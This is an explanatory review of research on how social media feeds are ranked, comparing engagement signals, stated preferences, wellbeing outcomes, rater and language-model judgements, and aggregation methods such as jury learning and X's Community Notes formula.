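The researchers hadn't committed to the re-ranking analysis in advance, and nobody used the resulting feed. There were only about twenty posts to sort, half of them chosen by the algorithm, so people may have had few civil posts from the other side to pick, while a platform could choose from far more posts.

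In another respect, the researchers had an easier task than a platform would, because they sorted posts by people's real answers. A platform would have to rely mostly on rough predictions of those answers, which could lose much of the improvement.

### The 2026 study of values on X

A newer study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of strangers' posts by looking only at posts from accounts each participant followed. It measured which of these posts X was more likely to put in the "For You" feed. The participants were 715 American X users recruited in September and October 2024, the same people whose feeds Stanford HAI described.

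They asked participants about their values in life and not about the posts. The survey covered 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition and security. A language model trained on people's labels then scored the values that each post expressed, using a method from *Whose Values?* (2025). Finally, the researchers calculated how closely each person's ranking of the 19 values matched the values in different sets of posts, on a scale from −1 to 1:

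| Posts compared with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| All posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X's algorithm favoured posts that tended to express other values. The average correlation for these posts was weak, at −0.15. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive (0.04) for Republicans. The finding is therefore fairly secure for Democrats but not for X users in general.

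X favoured posts expressing rule-following, security and tradition, and played down those expressing caring, dependability and concern for everyone. These tendencies appear to describe the algorithm's effect across the whole sample. If so, anyone who puts caring first will look badly served, even if X has learned that person's tastes. The partisan difference does fit an audit of X in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content, and right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content.

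Epstein and colleagues think that replies explain much of the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. X's formula gave replies far more weight than likes, so if a Democrat argues with a post about tradition, the algorithm may count her reply as a sign of interest and show her more such posts, which she may also argue with.

The evidence for this loop is thin. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, collected over 24 hours. Only 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the explanation with an experiment. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* also overstates the results by describing users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the table, likes and reposts clearly favour posts that match people's values, and only Democrats' replies favour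 posts that don't.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" and that X had known this. Bier said X had fixed the problem a month earlier by giving predicted replies a 15-fold boost when a friend wrote the post, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X published no figures to support this. If Bier is right, the fix still relied on an engagement signal, but it distinguished replies to friends from replies to provocative strangers. A platform can therefore correct some of the gap between engagement and what people value without surveying users, once it knows where the gap is.

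A person's values in life are also an uncertain guide to what they want in a feed. Someone who cares a lot about security may not want to read about burglaries every morning. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by letting people choose the values they wanted more of in their feeds. The order of posts in these feeds did not correlate with their order in the engagement feed. People could see the effect of their choices, but it was fairly subtle. They could recognise a feed built on one chosen value 72.6% of the time, but this fell to 61.5% with several values at once.

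### Aspiration or considered preference

People who trust revealed preference explain all these gaps by saying that survey answers describe who people would like to be. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, illustrates this view with people who say they want independent bookshops in their town but order books online, so the bookshops close.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument. Each customer decides only where to buy one book, and no single order closes a shop. Someone can prefer to buy this book online and still prefer a town with bookshops, without contradiction or self-deception. Similarly, a click shows that a person wanted to open one post at one moment. Milli and colleagues asked about future posts "like" it, so a person could click on a post and truthfully say they didn't want more like it.

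*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that their choices for an ideal feed partly reflected concerns about what other people should see, so some answers people give about feeds may not be about their own. The participants also thought about the balance of the feed as a whole, which a question about one post can't capture.

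Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested aspirations more directly. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various news articles, and trained models to predict both answers. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, based on either prediction or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the "actual" and "ideal" recommendations differed. Apart from the first row, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale:

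| | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so the ratings don't come only from people who were keen to read it. Those who got the "ideal" article enjoyed it less but felt their time was better spent. This is some evidence that people mean what they say about their ideals, because they still stood by them after reading.

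The first row gives less support to ideal preferences. When the models recommended what people would ideally read, 60% preferred the alternative, an article picked at random from a set of ten. The later ratings may also share the original problem, because someone who thinks they ought to read about personal finance may also think they ought to feel better off for having done so. And the experiment covered only one article per person, so it can't show whether anyone would want a feed of such articles for a month.

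Researchers disagree about how to word survey questions to avoid aspirational answers. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* recommends asking people in advance and in general terms, because their immediate reactions while scrolling reflect the biases that surveys should avoid. It cites early findings that most Americans say they want more accurate, nuanced, friendly and educational posts. But general questions make it easiest to give an admirable answer, since people don't have to give up anything specific.

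*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of people's ratings of AI chatbots, suggests that specific questions predict choices better than general ones. It compared what people said mattered to them in a response with the responses they rated highly. On average, their general priorities had almost no relation to the measurable text features they rewarded, but their requests about length matched the weight they gave to length.

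Better wording alone can't settle whether an answer is an aspiration or a considered preference, meaning one that the person would stand by after experience and reflection. The two do predict different results in several possible tests:

| Test | If the answer was only an aspiration | If it was a considered preference |
|---|---|---|
| Build people's feeds from their answers, with an easy way to switch back | Most switch back and are glad they did | Most stay, or regret switching back |
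| Ask again after some weeks with that feed | They ask for less of what they got | They give much the same answer |
| Change who will see the answers | The answers change | The answers stay the same |
| Interrupt scrolling with a short break | They return to the same posts | Many leave, or turn to what they had asked for |

The break is useful evidence because it relies on behaviour. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a break gives the reflective self a chance to take over. It should therefore make little difference to someone who still wants more posts, but end many visits that continue only on impulse. If people carried on exactly as before, it would be much harder to argue that their clicks don't reflect what they value. Switching back is weaker evidence on its own, because people may also do that on impulse.

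Milli and colleagues ran none of these tests, but one of their results counts against the view that answers are mostly aspirational. Participants asked for fewer posts from the other political side and accepted about as much hostility towards it as before. People who wanted to look fair-minded would have asked for posts from both sides and rejected hostile ones. A committed partisan might be proud of the participants' answers, but they look more like what people really wanted. For the same reason, a feed built on them might do little to reduce political hostility.

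## Do feeds ranked by judged quality leave people better off?

A platform could show people the posts they want on reflection, or the posts that careful raters think best, without making anyone better off, because each rating describes a single post and not the wellbeing of the person reading it.

A single post probably has very little effect on a viewer's wellbeing. These small effects may add up, as daily irritations do, or each may fade before the next post appears. The viewer's ratings of the posts could be the same in both cases.

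Ratings also leave out how much time people spend on a feed. A history video can deserve the top score and still keep a viewer up until two in the morning, and a survey about the video won't record the lost sleep. Ratings also miss the effect of the mix of posts. A rater would give eight careful reports on a war the same score, but the first may be worth reading while the eighth in a row may only depress the reader.

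Experiments that change people's feeds have measured how angry they feel while scrolling, how much they enjoy a platform, and how they have felt in general over the previous two weeks. Effects are harder to find on measures less directly related to the feed.

### Anger and sadness while scrolling

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder people's "For You" feeds on X as they loaded. The study later appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). The researchers used a language model to check each political post for the eight anti-democratic attitudes in Jia and colleagues' rubric, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up 10.6% of what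 participants saw before the extension changed their feeds.

The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in the summer of 2024. After three days with normal feeds, the extension changed some people's feeds for seven days. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down, so people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, so people saw 23% more. Short surveys appeared between posts, and participants answered a longer one after the experiment ended.

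| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Calm and excitement while scrolling | No significant change | No significant change |
| Warmth towards the other party while scrolling (0–100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
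| Emotions in the survey afterwards | No significant change | No significant change |

Moving about a tenth of the posts made people less angry and sad, but the final survey didn't detect this. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. However, in the final survey people rated how often they had felt each emotion on social media during the previous week, so even brief feelings counted. People may have forgotten how they felt, or the five-point scale may have been too coarse to show the change. Either way, a survey at the end of a study can miss an improvement that people reported at the time.

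The final survey covered emotions and political attitudes but not life satisfaction, so the experiment can't show whether a calmer week on X improved anything else.

### Enjoying a feed more than its posts

An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, is more informative about the mix of posts. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another put the newest first. The third, called "diversified extremity", ranked posts from the most active accounts lower, made toxic posts less likely to appear, and made constructive ones more likely to appear.

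The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. But they rated the content itself as slightly less enjoyable, according to a summary of the paper *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

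Those two answers can both be true. People may enjoy reading one clever insult aimed at the other party but tire of reading them every day. If that is what happened, a ranking model trained to predict how much people enjoy each post could have chosen the feed they enjoyed less as a whole. This is a problem for viewer ratings in particular, because nearly all of them are about single posts.

The published accounts report users' enjoyment of Bluesky, not their wellbeing. Brady and colleagues designed the experiment to detect effects of about 0.2 SD, much larger than the wellbeing effects that workshop participants thought ranking changes could produce. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not hold on other platforms.

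### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did measure wellbeing, in an experiment that was both larger and longer. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, picked three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension then sent people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds through a server that could reorder, remove or add posts. The researchers randomly gave two-sevenths of the people who signed up their normal feeds and split the rest equally between the five rankers:

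| Ranker | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that defied expectations about liberals or conservatives |
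| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both average Republicans and average Democrats |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed |

All five rankers relied on judgements from a source other than the viewer. The two bridging rankers used Jigsaw's classifiers, which learned partly from the trained raters who met every week. Challenging Stereotypes and Diverse Approval used OpenAI models as raters. GPT-4o, for example, was instructed to count a post about Texas producing more solar energy than California as surprising. Add News used two organisations' ratings of news outlets, not ratings of posts.

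The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. They answered a survey when they joined, and the researchers invited them to answer others just before the November 2024 election and in January 2025. To measure wellbeing, Stray and colleagues used the WHO-5, an index of five statements about the past two weeks, none of which mentions social media. People said how often they had felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and had days full of things that interested them.

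The researchers compared how much each group's answers had changed since the first survey. The table gives the differences from the control group in standard deviations (SD), with an asterisk marking results that were statistically significant at the 5% level. The last column shows the range of wellbeing effects that fit the data (the 95% confidence interval), calculated from the published standard errors.

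| Ranker | Affective polarization | Platform experience | Wellbeing | Range for wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 | −0.04 to +0.03 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.06 to +0.05 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.05 to +0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 | −0.04 to +0.07 |
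| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 | −0.07 to +0.04 |

None of the five rankers detectably changed wellbeing, individually or together. Even the best case in the first row, a gain of about 0.03 SD, would move an average person only from the 50th to the 51st percentile. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and other participants, men and women, or white and non-white participants.

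Affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other, fell slightly, by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is about as much as it has grown in the United States every two and a half years. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that earlier figure measures only warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 points came from people feeling less warmly towards their own side.

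The platform-experience index combines four questions about each site: whether, over the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection there, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. Experience worsened, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence on polarization. After a strict correction for the ten main outcomes the researchers had planned to test, the result on experience would still be significant, but the one on polarization would not.

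Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that the rankers may have removed posts people valued. The last explanation doesn't fit Add News, which removed nothing. Stray adds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the team never really tested the rankers on users first, as a platform would. Add News also didn't improve people's knowledge of the news, so it had no obvious benefit to offset the worse experience.

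Experts and language models chose posts for their civic value, and the people who received those posts had a slightly worse experience. This is some evidence against using rater labels.

### How much of people's lives the rankers reached

The rankers worked only in a desktop browser, where participants spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms combined. About half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. For them, the extension changed less than a tenth of their social media time, and their phones still showed the original feeds. Even on the desktop, the rankers did not move advertisements or posts without text.

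By the January survey, people had used the new feeds for 12 to 19 weeks, not six months. The two bridging rankers started on September 6, and the other three started in early October on X and Reddit and on October 21 on Facebook. The wellbeing estimate also draws on the pre-election survey, which more people answered. At that point the three later rankers had been running on Facebook for only one or two weeks, so any effect that builds up slowly would hardly have begun.

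Many participants dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 made it into the analysis, and the January survey received 3,739 responses. Dropout was about equal in the treatment and control groups, which keeps the comparison fair. But the dropout made the estimates less precise, and the people who stayed may not resemble those who left.

The choice of measure may also have hidden an improvement. All five WHO-5 statements describe good states, such as feeling cheerful or rested. Piccardi and colleagues found that a less hostile feed reduced anger and sadness without making people calmer or more excited, a change that might hardly affect WHO-5 scores. Stray and colleagues asked people in the feed whether reading the platform that day made them "angry, sad, or disgusted", but got too few answers to draw a conclusion.

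The rankers also barely changed how much time people spent on the platforms. Total desktop time across the three platforms changed by between −0.30 and +0.06 minutes a day, depending on the ranker. Stray and colleagues report pooled changes of −0.37 minutes on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X, but these figures may not describe all five rankers. They are nearly identical to the results for the two bridging rankers alone, and the five separate results for X average only about +0.13. All of these average changes are too small to give people meaningfully more time for sleep or friends.

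### What leaving Facebook altogether does

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019) tested a much more drastic change, which gives a sense of scale. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to give up the site for four weeks. About 61% named less than $102. The researchers paid a random group of these people $102 to deactivate their accounts before the 2018 midterm elections and compared them with the rest of that 61%.

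Deactivation freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other social media. Their subjective wellbeing, measured by an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, rose by 0.09 SD, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Allcott and colleagues estimated that this was 25–40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help and individual therapy.

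If giving up an hour of Facebook a day improves wellbeing by 0.09 SD, changing the order of posts for 8.5 minutes a day is unlikely to do much. Suppose a better feed does as much good per minute as leaving Facebook. The expected effect is then

0.09 × 8.5 ÷ 60 = 0.013 SD

The Challenge's wellbeing estimate had a standard error (its typical random error) of 0.019 SD, so the experiment had only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting an effect of 0.013 SD. To raise that chance to 80%, Stray and colleagues would have needed about 17 times as many participants, or roughly 160,000 people.

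Still, a feed that kept the posts people valued and dropped the rest could in principle do more for them than the 0.09 SD gain from leaving Facebook. People who left lost the good posts along with the bad ones, and scored 0.19 SD lower on an index of news knowledge, for example. But leaving also gave them an hour a day for other things. A better feed might not free up that time, and would take up more of it if better posts made people stay longer.

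About 80% of those who deactivated agreed that it had been good for them, although their measured wellbeing changed only slightly. Both results can be true, since many people could each have gained a little. But they suggest that a platform that asked users "Was this good for you?" could get very positive answers about a change that had barely affected their wellbeing.

During the four weeks, people were asked by text message how they felt, and their answers showed a positive effect that was not statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with surveys during scrolling detecting a change in mood and the later one detecting none. One possible reason is that people who have given up Facebook for a month know it and may expect to feel better, whereas most of Piccardi and colleagues' participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Allcott and colleagues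 looked for signs that participants had given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and found none.

The sample was limited to people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would give it up for less than $102. It was also younger, better educated and more left-leaning than Facebook's users overall. People who wanted more money may have been getting more out of the site, and might have gained less by leaving.

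### Steering a feed by later surveys

None of these experiments used people's reports about their lives to decide what to show them next. Stray and other researchers designed a study with Meta that would come closer to doing this. Members of the team describe the plan in WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*.

For three months, consenting Facebook users would repeatedly answer a survey about their experiences on the feed. The questions were adapted from the Online Social Support Scale and covered things like spending time with friends online and getting good advice. The researchers would then model how each person's answers related to the sources and topics in their feed. Finally, they would repeat the experiment, choosing posts that the model predicted would lead to better answers.

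This would avoid asking anyone to judge individual posts. If seeing eight war reports in a row wears people down, their later survey answers should show it, even if they would have called each report worthwhile. The survey measures social support on Facebook, which is narrower than wellbeing, but the team wanted to show that the method could work with any survey.

The modelling stage is also the weakest, because a correlation between people's feeds and their answers doesn't show that the feeds caused the answers. People who see many posts from friends may report more support because they have more friends. Showing more posts from friends to a lonely user with few friends on the site might do nothing for her or make her feel worse. The second run could expose such mistakes if a comparison group kept the ordinary ranking.

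When WIRED published the article, the team had spent two years on the project and had not yet run the experiment. The University of Toronto's contract with Meta guaranteed publication, let Meta object only on privacy or confidentiality grounds, and left the researchers free to explain why if the project stopped. As of December 2026, no results appear to be public, and it is unclear whether the experiment took place.

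### What the null result rules out

The Challenge is good evidence that making the political part of a desktop feed more constructive won't noticeably improve people's lives within a few months. It is much weaker evidence about wellbeing ratings, because no ranker used them. Four of the five rankers aimed to reduce polarization, and the fifth aimed to increase knowledge of the news. Nobody scored the posts on whether they would be good for the person reading them, so it is unknown whether the new feeds would have earned better wellbeing ratings than the old ones.

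Platform experience declined, so viewers might well have rated the experts' chosen posts worse. A supporter of viewer ratings could argue that the Challenge shows only what happens when experts choose posts without asking the people who will see them. That is fair, but it doesn't show that asking viewers would have helped. The data also can't establish whether a worse experience on the platforms carries over into the rest of life. A fall in wellbeing as large as the fall in platform experience, 0.038 SD, is just inside the range that fits the data.

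Stray gives three reasons to expect larger effects on polarization if a platform adopted such rankers. The rankers would reach people's phones, less polarized people would share less polarizing material, and journalists and politicians would adapt what they post. Some of this could also increase the effects on wellbeing, but it could increase the harm to people's experience too, so greater exposure would help only if the ranker promotes the right posts.

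The burden of proof therefore stays with those who want to train on wellbeing ratings. No published experiment appears to have ranked real feeds by such ratings and then found that people's lives improved. A large platform could test this for a year with hundreds of thousands of people, changing their feeds on both phones and computers. Even then, it should expect an average effect of a few hundredths of a standard deviation at most, unless people also spent much less time on the new feed. A small average effect could still hide a large benefit for a few people, such as those with eating disorders who stopped seeing diet videos. To detect that benefit, the platform would have to recruit enough people from the affected group to study them separately.

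## Whose judgement the ratings carry

A feed trained on ratings reflects the judgement of the people who gave them, whoever wrote the question, and whoever decided how to combine the answers. An average rating can hide harm to a small group, as can an average effect on wellbeing.

### Raters who differ from viewers

For *Whose Values?*, 1,079 Americans each completed a training exercise and a short test, then scored 30 posts from X for the 19 values in Schwartz's theory. Despite the training, two people's rankings of the values in the same post had an average correlation of only 0.20. All the raters of the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" agreed that it expressed concern for everyone, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. The correlation is unduly low for posts that express few values, so 0.20 probably understates how much people agreed.

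Some of the disagreement reflected the raters' own outlook. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly raters held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Republicans were more likely to see pleasure, humility and independent action.

Age also matters for some judgements. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several sets of ratings. Raters of toxic comments had an alpha of just 0.27, and age predicted their scores especially strongly. Raters in a safety dataset had an alpha of 0.24, but demographic traits predicted little. Matching raters to viewers by age might therefore improve the toxicity ratings and hardly change the safety ratings. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that culture affects safety ratings even in datasets not designed to provoke cultural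 disagreement. It also cites research in which raters' moral values and individual rating habits predicted their labels better than demographics did. Those are expensive to measure, so researchers often use age, sex and nationality instead.

A small panel of raters can be very unlike a platform's users. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) hired 34 Americans to label election posts from X for qualities such as hate speech, speculation and satire. Only two were under 35, and 24 were men. A platform that used their labels to rank posts for students would rely mostly on the judgement of men aged 35 or older.

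Raters' politics don't distort every task. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), party affiliation affected how raters classified the subject of a comment, but had no detectable effect on their judgements about vaccination or regret. Even when classifying subjects, Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other about as well as raters did overall. A platform should therefore test each question separately for political effects, and expect them to be larger for "Is this good for people?" than for "Does this mention a vaccine?"

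### Calm posts and respectable answers

A rubric can introduce a bias that raters reproduce by following it correctly. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes the scoring behind MySky, a feed available on Bluesky. Posts score higher for reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and lower for generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. The newsletter stresses that anger can be constructive, but a score built from these parts may not distinguish constructive anger from other anger.

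Suppose a mother writes that the council ignored three complaints about the crossing where a car killed her son. A classifier gives her post 0.9 for personal experience, 0.2 for reasoning and 0.8 for moral outrage. If outrage is subtracted, her post scores 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.3. A post about growing tomatoes, with 0.4 for personal experience, 0.1 for reasoning and no outrage, scores 0.5 and ranks above hers. These numbers are invented, but the same problem can arise under any rubric that subtracts for outrage regardless of its cause.

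Rubrics based on wellbeing have a similar weakness. Wu and Zhao's rubric counts positive emotion in a post's favour, so a post about grief starts at a disadvantage. A rule against fearmongering could also catch a genuine flood warning. Moderation has produced comparable mistakes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites reports from minority users that platforms mistook their posts calling out racism for hate speech. No published study appears to measure how often a wellbeing rubric demotes grief, protest or warnings. A platform could find out by having bereaved people, campaigners and emergency workers review the posts its rubric scores lowest.

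Viewers' own answers have a different bias, towards what sounds respectable, and this bias is probably stronger when other people can see the answers. Tournesol, a site run by a Swiss association, collects volunteers' judgements of YouTube videos. Contributors can keep a judgement private, but it then counts half as much, because outsiders can't check it for manipulation. Someone who is embarrassed by a preference therefore has to either make it public or accept that it counts for less.

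### Language models as raters

A language model applies a rubric more consistently than a crowd does, but it may be consistently wrong. In *Whose Values?*, GPT-4o's rankings of the values in a post had an average correlation of 0.165 with people's rankings, lower than the 0.20 between two people. Further training on 600 posts that raters largely agreed on raised the model's correlation to 0.294. The trained model matched individuals' rankings about as well as the average ranking of eight or more other people did.

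The researchers next adjusted GPT-4o's scores to each person, using 25 calibration questions about posts on which people tend to disagree. The correlation rose to 0.334. Men and Republicans gained most from this step, which suggests that the model's single "consensus" had suited them less well. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, but no single score can match the ratings of people who disagree.

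Using several models doesn't necessarily add independent opinions. Wang and colleagues gave six models from three companies the same instructions as their human raters. The best combinations of models showed more agreement (average alpha 0.70) than the best sets of human labels (0.62). That could mean the models were more accurate, or that they had learned from similar text and shared the same mistakes. When the researchers treated the human labels as correct, the models identified 90% of the speculation but only 68% of the satire. A feed that scores jokes as sincere claims could rank them too low and give inaccurate scores to the people who share them.

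Models also have political and cultural leanings. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites studies in which models' answers favoured Western values and left-leaning views. When thousands of people rate posts, some of their leanings cancel out, but a single model applies the same leanings to every post it scores.

The issue became more pressing when X began ranking posts with Grok, a language model made by Elon Musk's AI company. According to *Polarization by Default* (2026), Grok was ranking both the "For You" and "Following" feeds by November 2025. The study audited how language models select social media content and found systematic patterns in their choices. X's published code still describes a model that predicts likes, replies and other actions, so the use of Grok doesn't show that X now ranks posts by a model's opinion of their quality.

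### Averaging is a choice

Even if raters are perfectly honest and representative, the platform must decide how to combine their scores into one number. For example, it must decide whether a post that 60% of raters give a 5 and 40% give a 1 should rank above a post that everyone gives a 3.

| Rule | Post A | Post B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 3.4 | 3 | A |
| Majority (share who rate it higher than the other post) | 60% | 40% | A |
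| Rating from the least satisfied group | 1 | 3 | B |

The mean and the majority vote give the same result here, but they don't always. If the 60% had given post A a 4, its mean would have been 2.8 and B would have won on the mean, although most people would still have preferred A. The mean, unlike a majority vote, takes account of how strongly people feel. The third rule protects whoever likes a post least, but it lets a small group block something that nearly everyone else values.

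None of these rules is neutral, and which is best depends partly on why people gave a post a 1. If 40% of people find post A dull, a platform loses little by following the mean, but if the post makes them feel threatened, the case for the third rule is much stronger.

A personalised feed can avoid part of the problem by showing A to the people who would give it a 5 and B to the rest. The average rating is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, higher than if everyone saw the same post. This works for cookery and football, but less well if A is an insult aimed at the 40%, who may suffer from its popularity without ever seeing it. It also works less well in politics, where people's stated preferences already favour posts they agree with.

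### Predicting each rater and choosing a panel

Developers of most classifiers settle disagreements between raters by majority vote before training. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should instead decide openly whose views count. They used 107,620 social media comments, each labelled by five of 17,280 raters. When they reduced the toxicity scores to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed 35.9% of the time.

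Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment. It combines a representation of the text with one of the rater and one of the groups the rater belongs to, such as an age group or a political party.
2. Choose a jury, for example twelve seats with half for women and half for men.
3. Draw many juries at random that fit this description, and predict every juror's score.
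4. Take the mean score within each jury, then the median of those means. A few badly predicted jurors then have little effect on the result.

The method predicts individuals' ratings, so it doesn't assume that all women or all conservatives think alike. It also shows how the panel's makeup affects the ranking. In the two-post example, suppose the 40% who dislike post A all belong to one group. If that group holds six of the twelve seats, A's mean falls to 3, level with B's, and if it holds seven, A's mean falls to 2.67 and B ranks first.

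Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. Compared with the original pool of raters, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions of jurors' scores were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicted the same score for everyone.

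The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters affects the outcome and that a model can predict individual raters fairly well, but it didn't show that the new decisions were better for anyone. The moderators chose the juries, so the power to decide moved to them from the people who had assembled the dataset. A platform would also need raters from every group it wanted on a jury, and enough ratings from each to train the model.

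### Rewarding agreement across divides

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, uses another rule. Users write short notes correcting a post and rate each other's notes, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the original method, which is a form of matrix factorisation. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

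predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- iᵤ is how generous this user is.
- iₙ is how helpful the note is after allowing for everyone's viewpoint.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

Nobody tells the model who is on the left or the right. It starts with the ratings (1 for helpful, 0 for unhelpful) and looks for the values that minimise

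Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The last two terms penalise large values, five times as heavily for the i terms as for the f terms, so the model explains ratings by shared viewpoint where possible. A note gets a high iₙ only if users with different viewpoints rate it well. In the original version, a note needed an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all users are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and they have viewpoints of either +0.9 or −0.9:

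| | iₙ | fₙ | Predicted rating, +0.9 side | Predicted rating, −0.9 side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Bridging note | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If nine in ten raters are on the +0.9 side, the partisan note averages 0.81 and the bridging note 0.75, but only the bridging note passes the threshold. A feed could use the same formula with answers to "Was this post good for you?" instead of helpfulness ratings.

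In a survey of Twitter users, notes chosen this way did better than notes chosen by simpler rules, by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats. In a later survey, nearly 80% of Democrats called the chosen notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. Wojcik and colleagues also dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar one for people who wrote poor notes removed roughly half of the raters. The filtering keeps out careless and malicious people, but it can also exclude a minority that is usually outvoted.

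The single scale of viewpoints is another weakness. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided the left from the right, X had published 71.5% of those near the middle of the second scale, but only 11.7% of those furthest from the middle.

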